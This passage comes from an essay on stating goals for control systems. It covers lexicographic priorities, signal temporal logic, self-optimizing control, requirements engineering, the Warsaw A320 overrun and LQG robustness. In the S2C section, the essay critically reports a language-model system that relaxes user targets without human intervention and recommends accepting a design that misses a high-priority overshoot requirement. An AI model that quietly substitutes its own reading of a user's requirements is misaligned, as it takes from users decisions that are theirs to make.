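Mathematicians call this ordering lexicographic, because a dictionary also compares the second letters of two words only when the first letters match. Under this ordering, no amount of saved heat can make up for any extra cold.

A very large weight does not create a strict ranking. If w were a million, a saving of more than a million kilowatt-hours would still outweigh one degree-hour. No single-number cost function can reproduce a strict ranking of two continuous quantities. For each amount of cold, the outcomes that differ only in heat would need their own stretch of the number line, and these stretches could not overlap. Each stretch would therefore contain a fraction that is in no other stretch. But fractions can be listed one after another, unlike the values of a continuous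 quantity, so there are too few fractions for every amount of cold to have its own stretch.

The case for ranking comes from Mick Ashby (2020), in *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, who works at the W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive. His ethical regulator theorem names nine requisites and holds that they are necessary and sufficient for a regulator to be both effective and ethical. A regulator that only has to be effective needs six:

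- purpose;
- truth about the past and present;
- a variety of possible actions;
- predictability of their effects;
- intelligence to choose among them;
- influence on the system.

The other three are ethics, integrity and transparency.

Mick Ashby argues that purpose must be written as "unambiguously prioritized goals", because complex systems must satisfy several goals. Without well-defined goals, he says, a regulator can't be effective and might default to a goal that its society regards as unethical. He treats effectiveness as the product of six factors between 0 and 1, so a regulator with almost no clear purpose is almost useless however good its information. He adds that nobody can, or needs to, calculate meaningful values for these factors. Ethics is written as ranked rules, which an earlier abstract of his paper places above the goals for purpose. A machine that always obeys the highest-ranking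 rule that applies would then act ethically within the limits of the rules.

This is a good argument for settling conflicts between goals before a machine encounters them, but a weaker one for strict ranking, because a weight also settles conflicts unambiguously. With w = 0.5, anyone can work out whether a given amount of warmth justifies a given amount of heat. But ranking requires less agreement. A household may agree that warmth comes before thrift long before it agrees on how many kilowatt-hours a degree-hour of warmth is worth, and an inspector can check afterwards whether the controller ever sacrificed warmth.

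Strict ranking also has the drawback that any gain in the higher goal, however trivial, overrides any loss in the lower one. Suppose one controller leaves 1.00 degree-hours of cold and uses 40 kilowatt-hours, and another leaves 0.99 and uses 80. The second ranks higher, even though it uses twice as much energy to avoid a hundredth of a degree-hour of cold. Since continuous measurements rarely tie exactly, the lower goal would rarely affect the choice.

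The usual repair is to turn the higher goal into a threshold, such as "no more than 2 degree-hours of cold". Both controllers meet the threshold, so the one that uses less heat ranks higher. Cámara and colleagues use this arrangement for an auction website whose controller can add or remove servers and can leave optional content, such as recommendations, out of responses. The goals, in strict order of priority, are to keep the average response time within a limit, to include optional content in as many responses as possible, and to use as few servers as possible. They rule out trade-offs between the last two goals because they think a strict order better captures real situations.

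However, only the response time has a threshold, so even a tiny increase in the share of responses that include optional content would justify any number of extra servers. If the owners cared about the bill, they might set a threshold for that share too, perhaps at 95 per cent.

With a threshold, a small difference can still decide which controller is better. If the threshold is 2 degree-hours of cold, a controller that leaves 2.01 loses to one that leaves 1.99, whatever the difference in heat. Stating two levels can soften this. Sogokon and colleagues discuss spacecraft requirements in which pointing accuracy must be within 1 degree "as a threshold" and 0.08 degrees "as an objective". One of the settling times has a threshold of five minutes and an objective of two. Sogokon and colleagues treat the thresholds as critical to safety and the objectives as highly desirable. They also point to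 a proposal to sort requirements into safety, target and comfort, in that order.

### Signal temporal logic

Many everyday requirements concern the timing of events. The room should be warm whenever somebody is in it, or recover within twenty minutes after somebody opens a window. Signal temporal logic, or STL, is a formal language for such statements about quantities that vary over time. Its basic statements compare a quantity with a number, as in T > 19. Engineers combine them with "not", "and" and "or", and with operators for time:

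- □[a,b] φ means that φ holds at every moment between times a and b;
- ◇[a,b] φ means that φ holds at some moment between a and b;
- φ U[a,b] ψ means that ψ holds at some moment between a and b, and that φ holds until then.

Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, wrote almost exactly the aim for the heated room in this language. Their controller had to

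minimise total heating effort, subject to □[0,H] (occupied ⇒ T > comfort temperature).

In words, the temperature must be above the comfort level whenever somebody is in the room, up to the planning horizon H. They tested this in simulation, using a thermal model of a building that they had fitted to past data. The controller planned 24 half-hour steps ahead, carried out only the first, and then planned again from the new temperature. Setting up the optimisation took 4.1 seconds and solving it took 0.15, so the method looks practical for a building. However, the controller must know in advance when people will be in the room, and the method's correctness proof assumes a perfect forecast of disturbances.

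In a second case, Raman and colleagues required the mismatch between scheduled and actual generation on a simulated electricity grid to fall back below a small limit within a set time whenever it exceeded that limit. The controller met both deadlines they tried, 5 and 10 seconds. A setpoint could not express such a deadline, and a quadratic cost would encourage a quick recovery without guaranteeing one.

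An STL formula is either true or false of a record, but it also has a robustness score, which measures how comfortably the record satisfies it or how badly it fails. Raman and colleagues build the score up from its parts:

- for T > 19, the score is T − 19;
- "not" reverses the sign;
- "and" takes the lowest of the scores it joins, and "or" the highest;
- "always" takes the lowest score over time, and "eventually" the highest.

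If the temperature readings are 20, 19.5 and 21 °C, "always above 19" scores 0.5 and "eventually above 19" scores 2. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) explains that a positive score means the readings satisfy the formula and a negative score means they violate it. A score of zero is inconclusive.

This score also depends on choices about what matters. Under the formula "always within half a degree of 20 °C", heater A from before scores −0.5 and heater B scores −3.5, so both fail but A does better, as it did on peak error. The ranking reverses under the formula "within two hours, enter the half-degree band and stay there for the next eight", or ◇[0,2] □[0,8] (|T − 20| < 0.5). B satisfies this formula with a score of 0.5, while A fails with −0.5.

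Units can also affect the score. Suppose the formula requires the temperature to be above 19 °C and the power to be below 3 kilowatts. At 20 °C and 2.5 kilowatts, the margins are 1 degree and 0.5 kilowatts, so the score is 0.5, the power margin. If the engineer measures power in watts, the power margin becomes 500, and the score is 1, the temperature margin. Unless somebody rescales the quantities, the choice of units unintentionally weights the requirements.

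The score for "always" depends only on the worst moment, so a record that is bad once scores the same as one that is equally bad all day. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proposes a score based on averages over time instead. *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) describes another alternative, time robustness, which is how far a record can shift in time before the verdict changes. If the room reaches 19 °C twenty minutes before the occupant arrives, the warming could happen as much as twenty minutes later and still satisfy the requirement.

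STL can't express every goal. Sogokon and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to reach a square on a grid in the fewest possible steps. A record of one run shows whether the robot arrived, but not whether a shorter route existed, since that depends on other possible runs. For the same reason, an STL formula can limit the room to 40 kilowatt-hours a day but can't require the least heat that would keep it comfortable. Raman and colleagues therefore put comfort in the formula and heating effort in a cost function.

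Formulas can also become very hard to read. Sogokon and colleagues quote a requirement that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between being called there and opening its doors. The sentence is easy to follow, but its translation into a simpler temporal logic is notoriously unwieldy, and few people could check that the two match. To help with this, NASA developed a tool called FRET, in which engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English with an exact meaning before converting them into temporal logic.

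## From an informal aim to a measured quantity

A controller can respond only to quantities that a sensor measures, and most informal aims don't specify one. Somebody baking a cake wants it to taste good, but ovens have no sensor for taste. Skogestad (2004), in *Near-optimal operation by self-optimizing control*, suggests that the cost could be the average score from a panel of tasters, where 1 is the best and 10 the worst. That score arrives too late to control the oven. The cook therefore follows a cookbook, setting the thermostat to 200 °C and taking the cake out after 20 minutes. The thermostat compensates for a cold kitchen or low gas pressure without measuring taste.

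The cook relies on two proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something harder to measure. The panel's score stands in for a good cake, and the oven's temperature for the score. Skogestad's paper is mostly about choosing quantities like the oven's temperature once somebody has written down a cost.

### Choosing what to hold constant

Skogestad, who also co-wrote the textbook with the heated room, calls the approach self-optimizing control. Let u be the action that the controller chooses, d the disturbance and J(u, d) the cost. For each disturbance there is a lowest attainable cost, Jmin(d). The loss is the amount by which the actual cost exceeds it:

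L(u, d) = J(u, d) − Jmin(d).

A controller could estimate the disturbance and recalculate the best action whenever it changes, but this requires a detailed model of the plant. It is simpler to pick a measured variable and hold it at a fixed setpoint. Control is self-optimizing if the loss compared with optimal operation then stays acceptable as the disturbances change. Skogestad's examples include a marathon runner and central banks that hold inflation near a fixed rate.

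The runner wants the shortest total time and can choose how much power to put in. In a 100-metre sprint, the best power is the most the runner can produce. Over a marathon, the best power is below the maximum and changes with the slope of the road. The runner can't solve an optimisation problem on every hill, and so needs something to hold constant.

One option is the distance to the leader, say one metre. This works only while the runner has a leader to follow and can keep up. Another is speed, but the best speed is lower uphill, and on a steep hill the runner may be unable to hold the chosen speed. Heart rate is better because a runner who keeps it constant slows down on a climb and speeds up afterwards without having to measure the slope. The level of lactate in the muscles, which the runner feels as pain, would work in much the same way, but a heart-rate monitor is easier to read.

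Another problem with speed is that the length of the race is fixed, so choosing a constant speed also sets the finishing time, which is the quantity to be minimized. In the lecture slides *Self-optimizing control Theory*, Skogestad (2025) warns against ever choosing a value for that quantity. The runner can't meet a time shorter than the best attainable one, and will finish later than necessary if the chosen time is longer.

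Even heart rate is not quite ideal. In the slides' illustrative figures, each extra degree of slope raises the best heart rate by 0.25 beats per minute and lowers the best speed by 0.2 metres per second. On a four-degree climb, the runner should therefore let the heart rate rise by 1 and the speed fall by 0.8. The combination

heart rate + 1.25 × speed

stays the same, so a runner who held it constant would adjust correctly to any slope for which those figures hold.

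Skogestad gives four rules for choosing a controlled variable:

1. Its best value should hardly change when the disturbances change.
2. It should be easy to measure and to control accurately.
3. It should respond strongly to the controller's actions.
4. If the controller has several actions to choose, the variables should be independent of each other.

Speed breaks the first rule, because its best value depends on the slope. The third rule is needed because, if a variable barely moves when the action changes, a small error in measuring it leads to a large error in the action.

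### An ideal target with a poor sensor

A small example from Skogestad's slides makes the third rule concrete. The cost is

J = (u − d)².

The best action is u = d, which brings the cost to zero, so the loss equals the cost. Suppose d ranges from −1 to 1 and every sensor can be wrong by up to 1 in either direction. The controller can measure four quantities and holds one of them at zero, the best value for each when d is zero.

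| Quantity held at zero | Its ideal value | Worst loss with a perfect sensor | Worst loss with sensor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1(u − d) | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 20u | 20d | 1 | 1.10 |
| 10u − 5d | 5d | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| u | d | 1 | 4 |

The first quantity is the worst choice of the four, even though its ideal value is zero whatever the disturbance. If the sensor reads 1 too high, the controller pushes the true value down to −1. Then u − d is −10 and the loss is 100.

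With the third quantity and a sensor error n, the controller sets 10u − 5d + n to zero, so u − d equals −0.5d − 0.1n. This is at most 0.6 in size, so its square is at most 0.36. The ideal value of this quantity moves with the disturbance, but the sensor error changes u by only a tenth of the error's size.

The quantities 20u and u contain the same information, yet their losses are 1.10 and 4. The difference comes from the sensor, which responds twenty times as strongly in one case for the same error. Multiplying the reading of u by 20 in software wouldn't help, because it would multiply the error too. (The slides give 100, 1.0025 and 0.26 for the first three quantities, because they limit the disturbance and the sensor error jointly, so that the two can't both be at their worst. The order is the same.)

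Combining two mediocre measurements can produce a good one. Subtracting a quarter of the reading of 20u from the reading of 10u − 5d leaves 5(u − d), whose ideal value is always zero. The two sensor errors add up to at most 1.25, so u − d is at most 0.25 and the worst loss is about 0.06. When Skogestad combines all four measurements, he gives nearly all the weight to these two, in almost the same ratio.

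A distillation column, which separates a mixture by boiling it, shows how this happens in a plant. In the slides' version, u is the flow of liquid returned to the column and d is the rate at which the mixture comes in. The product's temperature is 0.01(u − d) and the temperature inside the column is u − 0.8d. With the same disturbance and sensor errors as before, the worst loss is 1.44 when the engineer controls the temperature inside the column. It is 10,000 when the engineer controls the product's temperature, which might seem the natural choice to someone who cares about the product.

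A bad choice of what to hold constant can also make a goal impossible to meet. In Skogestad's petrol-blending example, the controllers must keep the octane number at 98 while using the cheapest mixture of several streams. If the octane number of one stream rises from 95 to 97, holding the flow of one of the other streams at its old best value costs only about 0.3 per cent more than the minimum. Holding a different flow at its old best value would require a negative flow elsewhere.

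All of these calculations start from a cost that somebody has already chosen. If the panel likes sweeter cakes than the family does, the oven temperature that gets the best panel score may still produce a cake the family dislikes. The calculations also assume that the formulas linking the sensors to the plant are correct. A sensor that is supposed to measure 10u − 5d might measure something else in conditions nobody planned for.

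### What a machine can sense and do

Software engineers have studied these links between sensors and the world in their own terms. In *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, Jackson and Zave (1995) distinguish a requirement, which states what should be true in the world, from a specification, which in their narrow sense describes only how the machine should behave where it meets the world. The term "machine specification" distinguishes this narrow sense from the full specification of a control system.

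Their example is a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo, with a coin slot, a barrier and a lock. The zoo requires that nobody enter without paying and that anybody who has paid be able to enter. The computer can detect a coin and a push on the barrier, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. It can't detect a visitor entering, which both requirements are about.

Jackson and Zave give three rules that a requirement must satisfy before a programmer can use it as a machine specification. The requirement may mention only events that the machine shares with the world, it may restrict only events that the machine controls, and it must depend only on what has already happened. The requirement "entries never exceed payments" breaks the first rule.

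Two facts about the turnstile close the gap. Visitors have to push the barrier before each entry, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Entries therefore never exceed pushes, and the machine can keep pushes from exceeding coins by locking the barrier whenever the two counts are equal. This gives

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins,

which implies the zoo's first requirement. The rule also lets a teacher pay for a whole class before anyone goes in, which the zoo wanted to allow. But if a child can crawl under the barrier, the machine does everything in its specification and the zoo still admits somebody who hasn't paid.

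Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the general pattern as

E, S ⊢ R.

E is a set of assertions about the environment, the part of the world that the machine deals with. S is the machine specification, R is the requirement, and ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by logic alone. S and R describe what we want to be true, while E describes what is true whatever the machine does.

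E often has to be quite exact. In Jackson's example of a lift, the sensor at each floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. A rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. If the machine stops the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car halts 0.25 inches below the floor. If worn brakes let the car travel 12 inches instead, it would halt 3.75 inches above the floor, although the software would still satisfy S.

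Some assertions in E concern what people do. Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* gives the example of a car whose handbrake releases itself when the driver wants to set off. The software can't detect what the driver wants, so it releases the brake when the engine speeds up. This relies on drivers pressing the accelerator when they want to leave, and on the engine not speeding up for other reasons. But van Lamsweerde also notes that the engine speeds up when the air conditioner starts. A driver who parked on a hill and switched on the air conditioning could therefore set the car rolling, a risk that the handbrake's designer could easily miss.

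Everyday words make E even harder to write. Jackson asks whether a cancelled flight is a flight, and points out that "sale" and "payment" mean different things to different people. A key press on a keyboard is unambiguous because engineers designed the keyboard to make it so. Machine specifications can therefore be exact in a way that requirements usually can't. Jackson advises building requirements from a few basic terms that people can recognise reliably, and defining the other terms from those.

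### "On the ground" at Warsaw

An airliner's braking system needs a test for whether the aircraft is on the ground. Spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift, and reversers, which turn the engines' thrust forwards, help an aircraft to stop on a runway but could bring it down in flight. No single sensor reports "on the ground", so the software has to infer it. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions on the A320:

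- The spoilers, if the crew had selected them, extended when the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs were compressed, or when the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots.
- The reversers, if the crew had selected them, deployed only when the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed.
- The wheel brakes, in their normal mode, worked once the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 80 per cent of a reference speed that a computer calculated.

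Compressing one shock absorber took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms. The crew could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers.

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt came in to land at Warsaw in heavy rain. Pilots ahead of it had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached faster than usual. The tailwind at touchdown was about 18 knots, over the limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right landing gear touched down first.

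| Time | Distance along the runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | right main leg touches down |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | nose wheel touches down |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | crew select full reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | left main leg registers touchdown |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | spoilers fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | reversers at full power |
| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | aircraft leaves the end of the runway |

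The aircraft used up 755 metres, more than a quarter of the runway, in the nine seconds between the first touch and the left leg's touchdown. The wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. Of the 70 people on board, the captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

The software appears to have applied its conditions correctly. The false step was the assumption that an aircraft rolling along a runway either presses down on both legs or spins the wheels on both. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots the wings still carried 49.5 of the aircraft's 58.8 tonnes. That left 9.3 tonnes on the landing gear, when compressing both shock absorbers took at least 12.6. Even with the wings level, Leyman calculated, the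 braking sequence would have started about four seconds late. The wheels didn't turn fast enough either, because the tyres were aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water. (Leyman describes the wheel-speed condition slightly differently, as requiring only one main wheel on the ground.)

Being "on the ground" may not have been a yes-or-no matter, since the right wheels were touching the runway while the wings carried about 84 per cent of the weight. The conditions were also partly circular. Extending the spoilers is the usual way to shift weight from the wings to the wheels, but the spoilers couldn't extend until the wheels carried enough weight or were turning fast enough.

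A looser test would have helped that evening. Leyman considered one that required only one main leg and the nose wheel to be on the ground, as on the larger A330 and A340. But any such test has to balance the danger of disabling the brakes on the runway against the danger of releasing spoilers or reversers in the air, and the words "on the ground" don't specify how to do that.

The test was also only one of several causes. The Main Commission attributed the accident to incorrect decisions and actions by the crew, and said the aircraft's design had affected those actions. In Leyman's model, removing the delay alone would have stopped the aircraft after 2,745 metres, on a runway he took to be 2,830 metres long. Keeping the extra airspeed within the 20 knots that Lufthansa allowed would have stopped it after 2,700 metres. Leyman thought it was not useful to single out one cause.

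The Main Commission recommended studying a way for crews to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency even when the automatic conditions are not met. An override lets pilots act on their own judgement instead of the sensor readings, which helps when the assumptions behind the automatic conditions fail. It could still have failed at Warsaw, where the crew felt the bump of the right leg and wrongly thought both legs were down.

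### Fourteen requirements for an engine

Requirements for real machines usually start as sentences that somebody has to translate into formal ones. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues did this for the software that controls a civil jet engine in *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021). According to a companion paper, *FRETting about Requirements* (2021), the software is mainly meant to manage thrust, regulate the compressors and keep the engine within safe limits. An industrial partner, United Technologies Research Center in Ireland, supplied 14 requirements in English and 20 test cases.

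The first requirement applies when a sensor is faulty and the engine is following the pilot's commands. Settling time, overshoot and steady-state error must then stay "within predefined, acceptable limits". Luckcuck and colleagues first wrote this in the restricted English of NASA's tool FRET, roughly as "if there are sensor faults and the controller is tracking pilot commands, the controller shall satisfy the control objectives". This gave the requirement an exact logical structure but left "sensor faults" and "control objectives" undefined.

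They then used a test case to split the requirement into three more detailed ones. The one for settling time defines a sensor fault as a reading more than R away from its nominal value, or no reading at all. It requires the settling time to lie between zero and a quantity called settlingTimeMax. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reports that the 14 requirements had become 42 by the end of the work.

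Details can change when a requirement is formalised. The test case describes a sensor whose reading deviates by at most R per cent, whereas the formal requirement applies when the reading deviates by more than R per cent. The formal version fits the study's definition of a sensor fault, but an engineer would have to ask the partner which version was intended.

Even the detailed version doesn't give a number of seconds. Until someone chooses values for R and settlingTimeMax, nobody can tell whether a particular engine settles quickly enough. Leaving them as symbols means the researchers don't have to invent limits that only the engine's makers can set.

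Luckcuck and colleagues checked the translation in repeated meetings with the partner's engineers. FRET helps by drawing a diagram of when each requirement applies. They then attach the formal requirements to a model of the design, and a program called a model checker searches the model for behaviour that violates them. If it finds any, the design or the requirement may be wrong, and people have to work out which. If it finds none, the design satisfies the formal requirements, but these may still differ from what the partner meant.

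### Who decides what "fast" means

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Natural Language to Certified H-infinity Controllers*, gave the translation to a language model. Their system, S2C, takes a request in English and a mathematical model of the plant. One language-model agent turns the request into numerical targets, a solver computes a controller, and other agents test it and revise the targets if it falls short. The first agent's instructions include these readings:

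| Word in the request | Numerical target |
|---|---|
| "fast" | settling time of 2 to 3 seconds |
| "smooth" | overshoot of 5 to 10 per cent |
| "strongly reject" | H∞ norm of 1.5 to 2.0 |

The researchers wrote these readings into the instructions without making them depend on the plant. Two or three seconds might suit a small motor but would be far too short for the heated room. To settle within 3 seconds, S2C's formula requires errors to die away at a rate of 3.9/3, or 1.3 per second. Warming the air in the room by one degree takes 100,000 joules, so a proportional controller would have to supply about 130,000 watts for each degree of error, while the heater in the earlier example ran at 2,000 watts.

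A number in the request overrides the standard reading. In the paper's worked example, the user asks for a "fast settling time" and gives a target of 16 seconds, which the language model uses. If the user had left out the number, the target under the standard reading would have been at most a fifth as long.

S2C checks each controller by simulating 50 runs from different starting states and calculating how strongly it lets disturbances through. The solver also proves an upper limit on that amplification. On 14 benchmark plants, S2C always found a stable controller, and within six rounds it met every target it enforced. These are good results, but none of the checks tests whether the numerical targets match what the user meant.

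The worked example shows that overshoot was not among the enforced targets. The user wanted overshoot below 10 per cent and marked this as a high priority. Over six rounds, overshoot fell from 93.9 to 34.2 per cent, still above the target. Settling time, which the language model had classed as only a medium priority, fell from 18.6 to 15.9 seconds and met its target. The model then recommended accepting the design. It correctly explained that the solver's method does not limit overshoot, and suggested other methods that S2C did not include.

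The agent that revises the targets has considerable freedom. Its instructions are to relax the lowest-priority targets when no controller can meet them all, and to make changes of 20 to 40 per cent after many unsuccessful rounds. In the fourth round of the example, it proposed a settling time of 17 seconds instead of 16. This was within the user's two-second tolerance, but the system was built to make such revisions without human intervention.

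Jackson and Zave wrote that determining the requirements is the customer's prerogative. In the engine study, the partner's engineers could object to an interpretation of a requirement before anyone relied on it. In S2C, the researchers defined "fast" before any user described a plant, and the language model recommended which unmet target to give up. A user who reads the final figures can still reject the design, but someone who sees only that the controller is "certified" may not realise it depends on choices they could reject.

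Jackson's distinction between facts and wishes suggests where a system like this should stop and ask. As van Lamsweerde points out, people can negotiate or weaken a wish, but not a fact. A language model can establish without asking anyone that this solver cannot guarantee an overshoot below 10 per cent, because that is a fact about the method. Whether an overshoot of 34 per cent is good enough depends on what the user wants the plant for. The user may not be able to tell from the percentage alone, and might have to watch a simulated response before knowing what to ask for.

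## Whether the goal can be settled before design begins

A user who has to see a simulated response before knowing what to ask for can't settle the goal in advance. Most engineers would still want that user to write something down first, and the usual design sequences put the specifications before the controller. The argument that good control needs a goal doesn't show that the goal must come first, because it holds even if somebody chooses the goal last.

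### What an early goal is good for

One reason to fix the goal early is to make comparisons fair. Of the two heaters compared earlier, B has the smaller sum of absolute errors and A has the smaller sum of squared errors. If the makers choose a measure after the trial, each can pick the one that favours its own heater. Agreeing on a measure beforehand prevents this, so the trial can identify a winner.

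If the goal is set early, tests can also reveal that the system fails to meet it. The X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, first flew in 1984. The main objective of its dynamics and control flight tests was to demonstrate the design goals for handling and for stability margins (Gera, 1986, *Dynamics and Controls Flight Testing of the X-29A Airplane*). Stability margins are the amounts by which the real aircraft can differ from the engineers' model before the controlled aircraft becomes unstable. The goals existed before the first flight, so a measured margin could fall short of them.

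Without a record of the original goal, the standard tends to drift towards whatever somebody has built. In the S2C example, the user asked for overshoot below 10 per cent, and the design's overshoot was 34 per cent. Anyone could see the gap because the request was on record. Without that record, 34 per cent might have seemed normal for that kind of plant, and the next designer might have used it as a starting point.

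Major changes to a control system are also usually not feasible once flight tests have validated the engineers' models, because they are expensive and often bring back uncertainty that the tests had removed (Bosworth and Cox, 1989, *A Design Procedure for the Handling Qualities Optimization of the X-29A Aircraft*). When Bosworth and Cox set out to make the X-29 more agile, they kept the structure of its control system and adjusted four numbers in it. If the engineers had been able to put agility first from the start, they could have chosen the structure to suit it.

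All this favours stating a goal early, but none of it shows that people can state the right one.

### The optimal controller that tolerated almost no error

In the 1960s and early 1970s, many control theorists favoured a method called linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The engineer supplies a linear model of the plant, a quadratic cost function and a description of the random noise, then calculates the controller with the lowest average cost. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Special Issue on Multivariable Stability Margin*, report that the method disappointed people who tried it on realistic problems. In one classified study, an LQG controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately rough seas.

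John Doyle published a small example in 1978 that showed how badly such a controller could do. The plant has two quantities, x₁ and x₂, that grow if left alone:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w

dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w

Here u is the controller's action and w is a random disturbance of intensity σ. The number m is the actual strength of the actuator divided by the strength in the engineer's model, so m = 1 if the model is right. The controller measures only x₁, with some noise. The cost is the long-run average of

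q(x₁ + x₂)² + u²,

where q sets the importance of error relative to effort.

The optimal controller has two parts. A Kalman filter, which is a method of estimating hidden quantities from noisy measurements, keeps running estimates of x₁ and x₂. The controller then applies −f times their sum. The filter corrects its estimates by d times the gap between the measurement it expected and the one it received. The best values are

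f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ).

To know what to expect, the filter has to predict the effect of the controller's own actions, and it does this on the assumption that m = 1. If the actuator is stronger than that, the predictions are wrong, so the estimates are wrong, and the controller acts on them. The loop can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df).

With q and σ both at 100, the upper limit is 1.0067, and with both at 10,000 it is about 1.0001. In the second case, an actuator 0.02% stronger than the model assumes would make x₁ and x₂ grow without bound. Doyle noted that engineers often raised q and σ relative to the other weights, hoping to make a controller less sensitive.

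Skogestad has since recalculated the example with more reasonable weights and found that they don't avoid the problem. The limits are widest when q and σ approach zero, where d and f are both 4, and even there the formula gives 1.0625 and 0.875. An actuator 7 per cent too strong, or 13 per cent too weak, makes the loop unstable. The lower limit is too generous, because the inequality is necessary for stability but not sufficient. The full stability test puts it at about 0.92, so a loss of 8 per cent is enough to make the loop unstable. Errors of this size are common. Gera illustrated the effect of a 25 per cent error in the predicted strength of the X-29's control surfaces.

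The cost function does not prevent this. It averages over random disturbances but is calculated only at m = 1, as if the model were exact, so a controller's score is unaffected by the infinite true cost at m = 1.07.

Tolerance was easy to leave out of the goal because a simpler version of the problem guarantees it. When the controller can measure every quantity in the plant, the optimal controller for a quadratic cost keeps the system stable even if its gain falls by half or rises by any amount. Safonov and Fan credit the 1975 proof to a student named P. K. Wong. Stability under these changes is no longer guaranteed once the filter is added.

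Skogestad compared several controllers for the same plant. The delays in the table are in units of the time an uncorrected error in x₂ takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7.

| Controller | Lowest m | Highest m | Extra delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle's, with q = σ = 1 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| Doyle's, with q = 1 and σ = 10¹² | 0.90 | 1.0000002 | 0.25 |
| Both quantities measured, q = 1 | 0.47 | no limit | 0.27 |
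| Both quantities measured, q = 1000 | 0.06 | no limit | 0.045 |
| Filter designed for a huge disturbance in x₂ only | 0.47 | 167 | 0.27 |
| Simple controller tuned by a standard rule | 0.33 | no limit | 0.08 |

The fifth controller recovers nearly all the lost tolerance, but only because the engineer designs the filter for a disturbance about a trillion times stronger than the real one. The engineer wants tolerance but has no term for it in the cost, so he or she gets it indirectly, by exaggerating the disturbance until the resulting controller is tolerant.

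"Tolerance" also covers more than one requirement. The fourth controller withstands much larger errors in strength than the third, but only a sixth as much delay. Someone who noticed Doyle's problem and asked only that the controller tolerate a wide range of m could get one that fails if its computer is slightly slow.

### Optimal and good

The requirement missing from LQG had been stated before 1978. In *Good, bad, or optimal?*, Rosenbrock and McMorran (1971) argued that using quadratic optimal control to keep an industrial plant near a steady state is usually not feasible and, where it is feasible, can have serious defects. Safonov and Fan quote them as saying that the theory had left out an "essential requirement", that the system should keep an adequate stability margin when the strengths of its loops change "in all combinations".

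In a plant with several loops, each loop may tolerate a large change while the others stay as modelled, yet small changes in all of them together may make the plant unstable. Engineers who checked one loop at a time would miss this, as Doyle showed with another example a year after the first.

As Rosenbrock and McMorran's title suggests, a controller can be optimal and still be bad, if the formula leaves out something that people need.

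The history of LQG shows that experts can overlook a goal that could have been stated in advance. Stability margins had been part of the classical theory of single loops for decades, so a designer in 1970 who had read the older books could have written the requirement down. Safonov and Fan blame later textbooks for reducing one of these margins to little more than an aid to other calculations. The experts applying LQG to aircraft and submarines looked for what was missing only after their designs had disappointed them.

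A specification that includes margins can still be incomplete, because the usual margins describe only small movements. In a December 1989 lecture, *Respect the Unstable*, the engineer Gunter Stein discussed what happens when the movements are large. In simulations of an X-29 controller that limited how fast the control surfaces could move, small commands gave a normal response. Once a command was large enough to reach that limit, a slight increase made the aircraft diverge. The Swedish Gripen fighter, also unstable without its controller, had crashed while landing that February. In the printed lecture, Stein (2003) cites press reports that blamed the same kind of limit, though the official findings were still to come.

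### When no controller can meet the goal

An exactly specified goal may also turn out to be impossible to achieve. Parts of control theory deal with such limits, and one of the oldest, found by Hendrik Bode, explains a long dispute over the X-29 aircraft.

Let S(ω) be the size of an error with feedback divided by its size without, for a disturbance that oscillates at frequency ω. Where S is below 1 the feedback helps, and where it is above 1 the feedback makes things worse. Bode's integral concerns the total of its logarithm over all frequencies. For a stable plant and controller, provided the loop's response dies away fast enough at high frequencies,

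∫ ln S(ω) dω = 0.

Any reduction in errors at some frequencies therefore increases them at others. If feedback halves the errors over one band of frequencies, it must double them over another band of the same width, or increase them by 10 per cent over a band about seven times as wide. Stein compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move the dirt elsewhere but can't get rid of it.

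If the plant is unstable, there is dirt left over even before the digging starts. The integral then equals π times p, where p is the rate at which an uncorrected error grows. (If errors can grow in several ways, the rates add up.)

Spreading the dirt too thinly to notice over the high frequencies would require precise control there, but at those frequencies metal bends, computers lag and the engineer's model stops being reliable. All the digging and piling up has to happen below the highest frequency at which the loop still behaves as designed, which Stein called its available bandwidth.

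Engineers made the X-29 unstable on purpose, because a stable aircraft needs a tail that pushes down, against the lift of the wings. They wanted slight instability at supersonic speeds, but the point where lift acts moves forward when an aircraft slows to subsonic speeds, which made the X-29 violently unstable. Stein put p, the rate at which the instability grows, at 6 per second, which he compared to balancing a stick one foot long. At that rate, a small error in pitch would double in about an eighth of a second.

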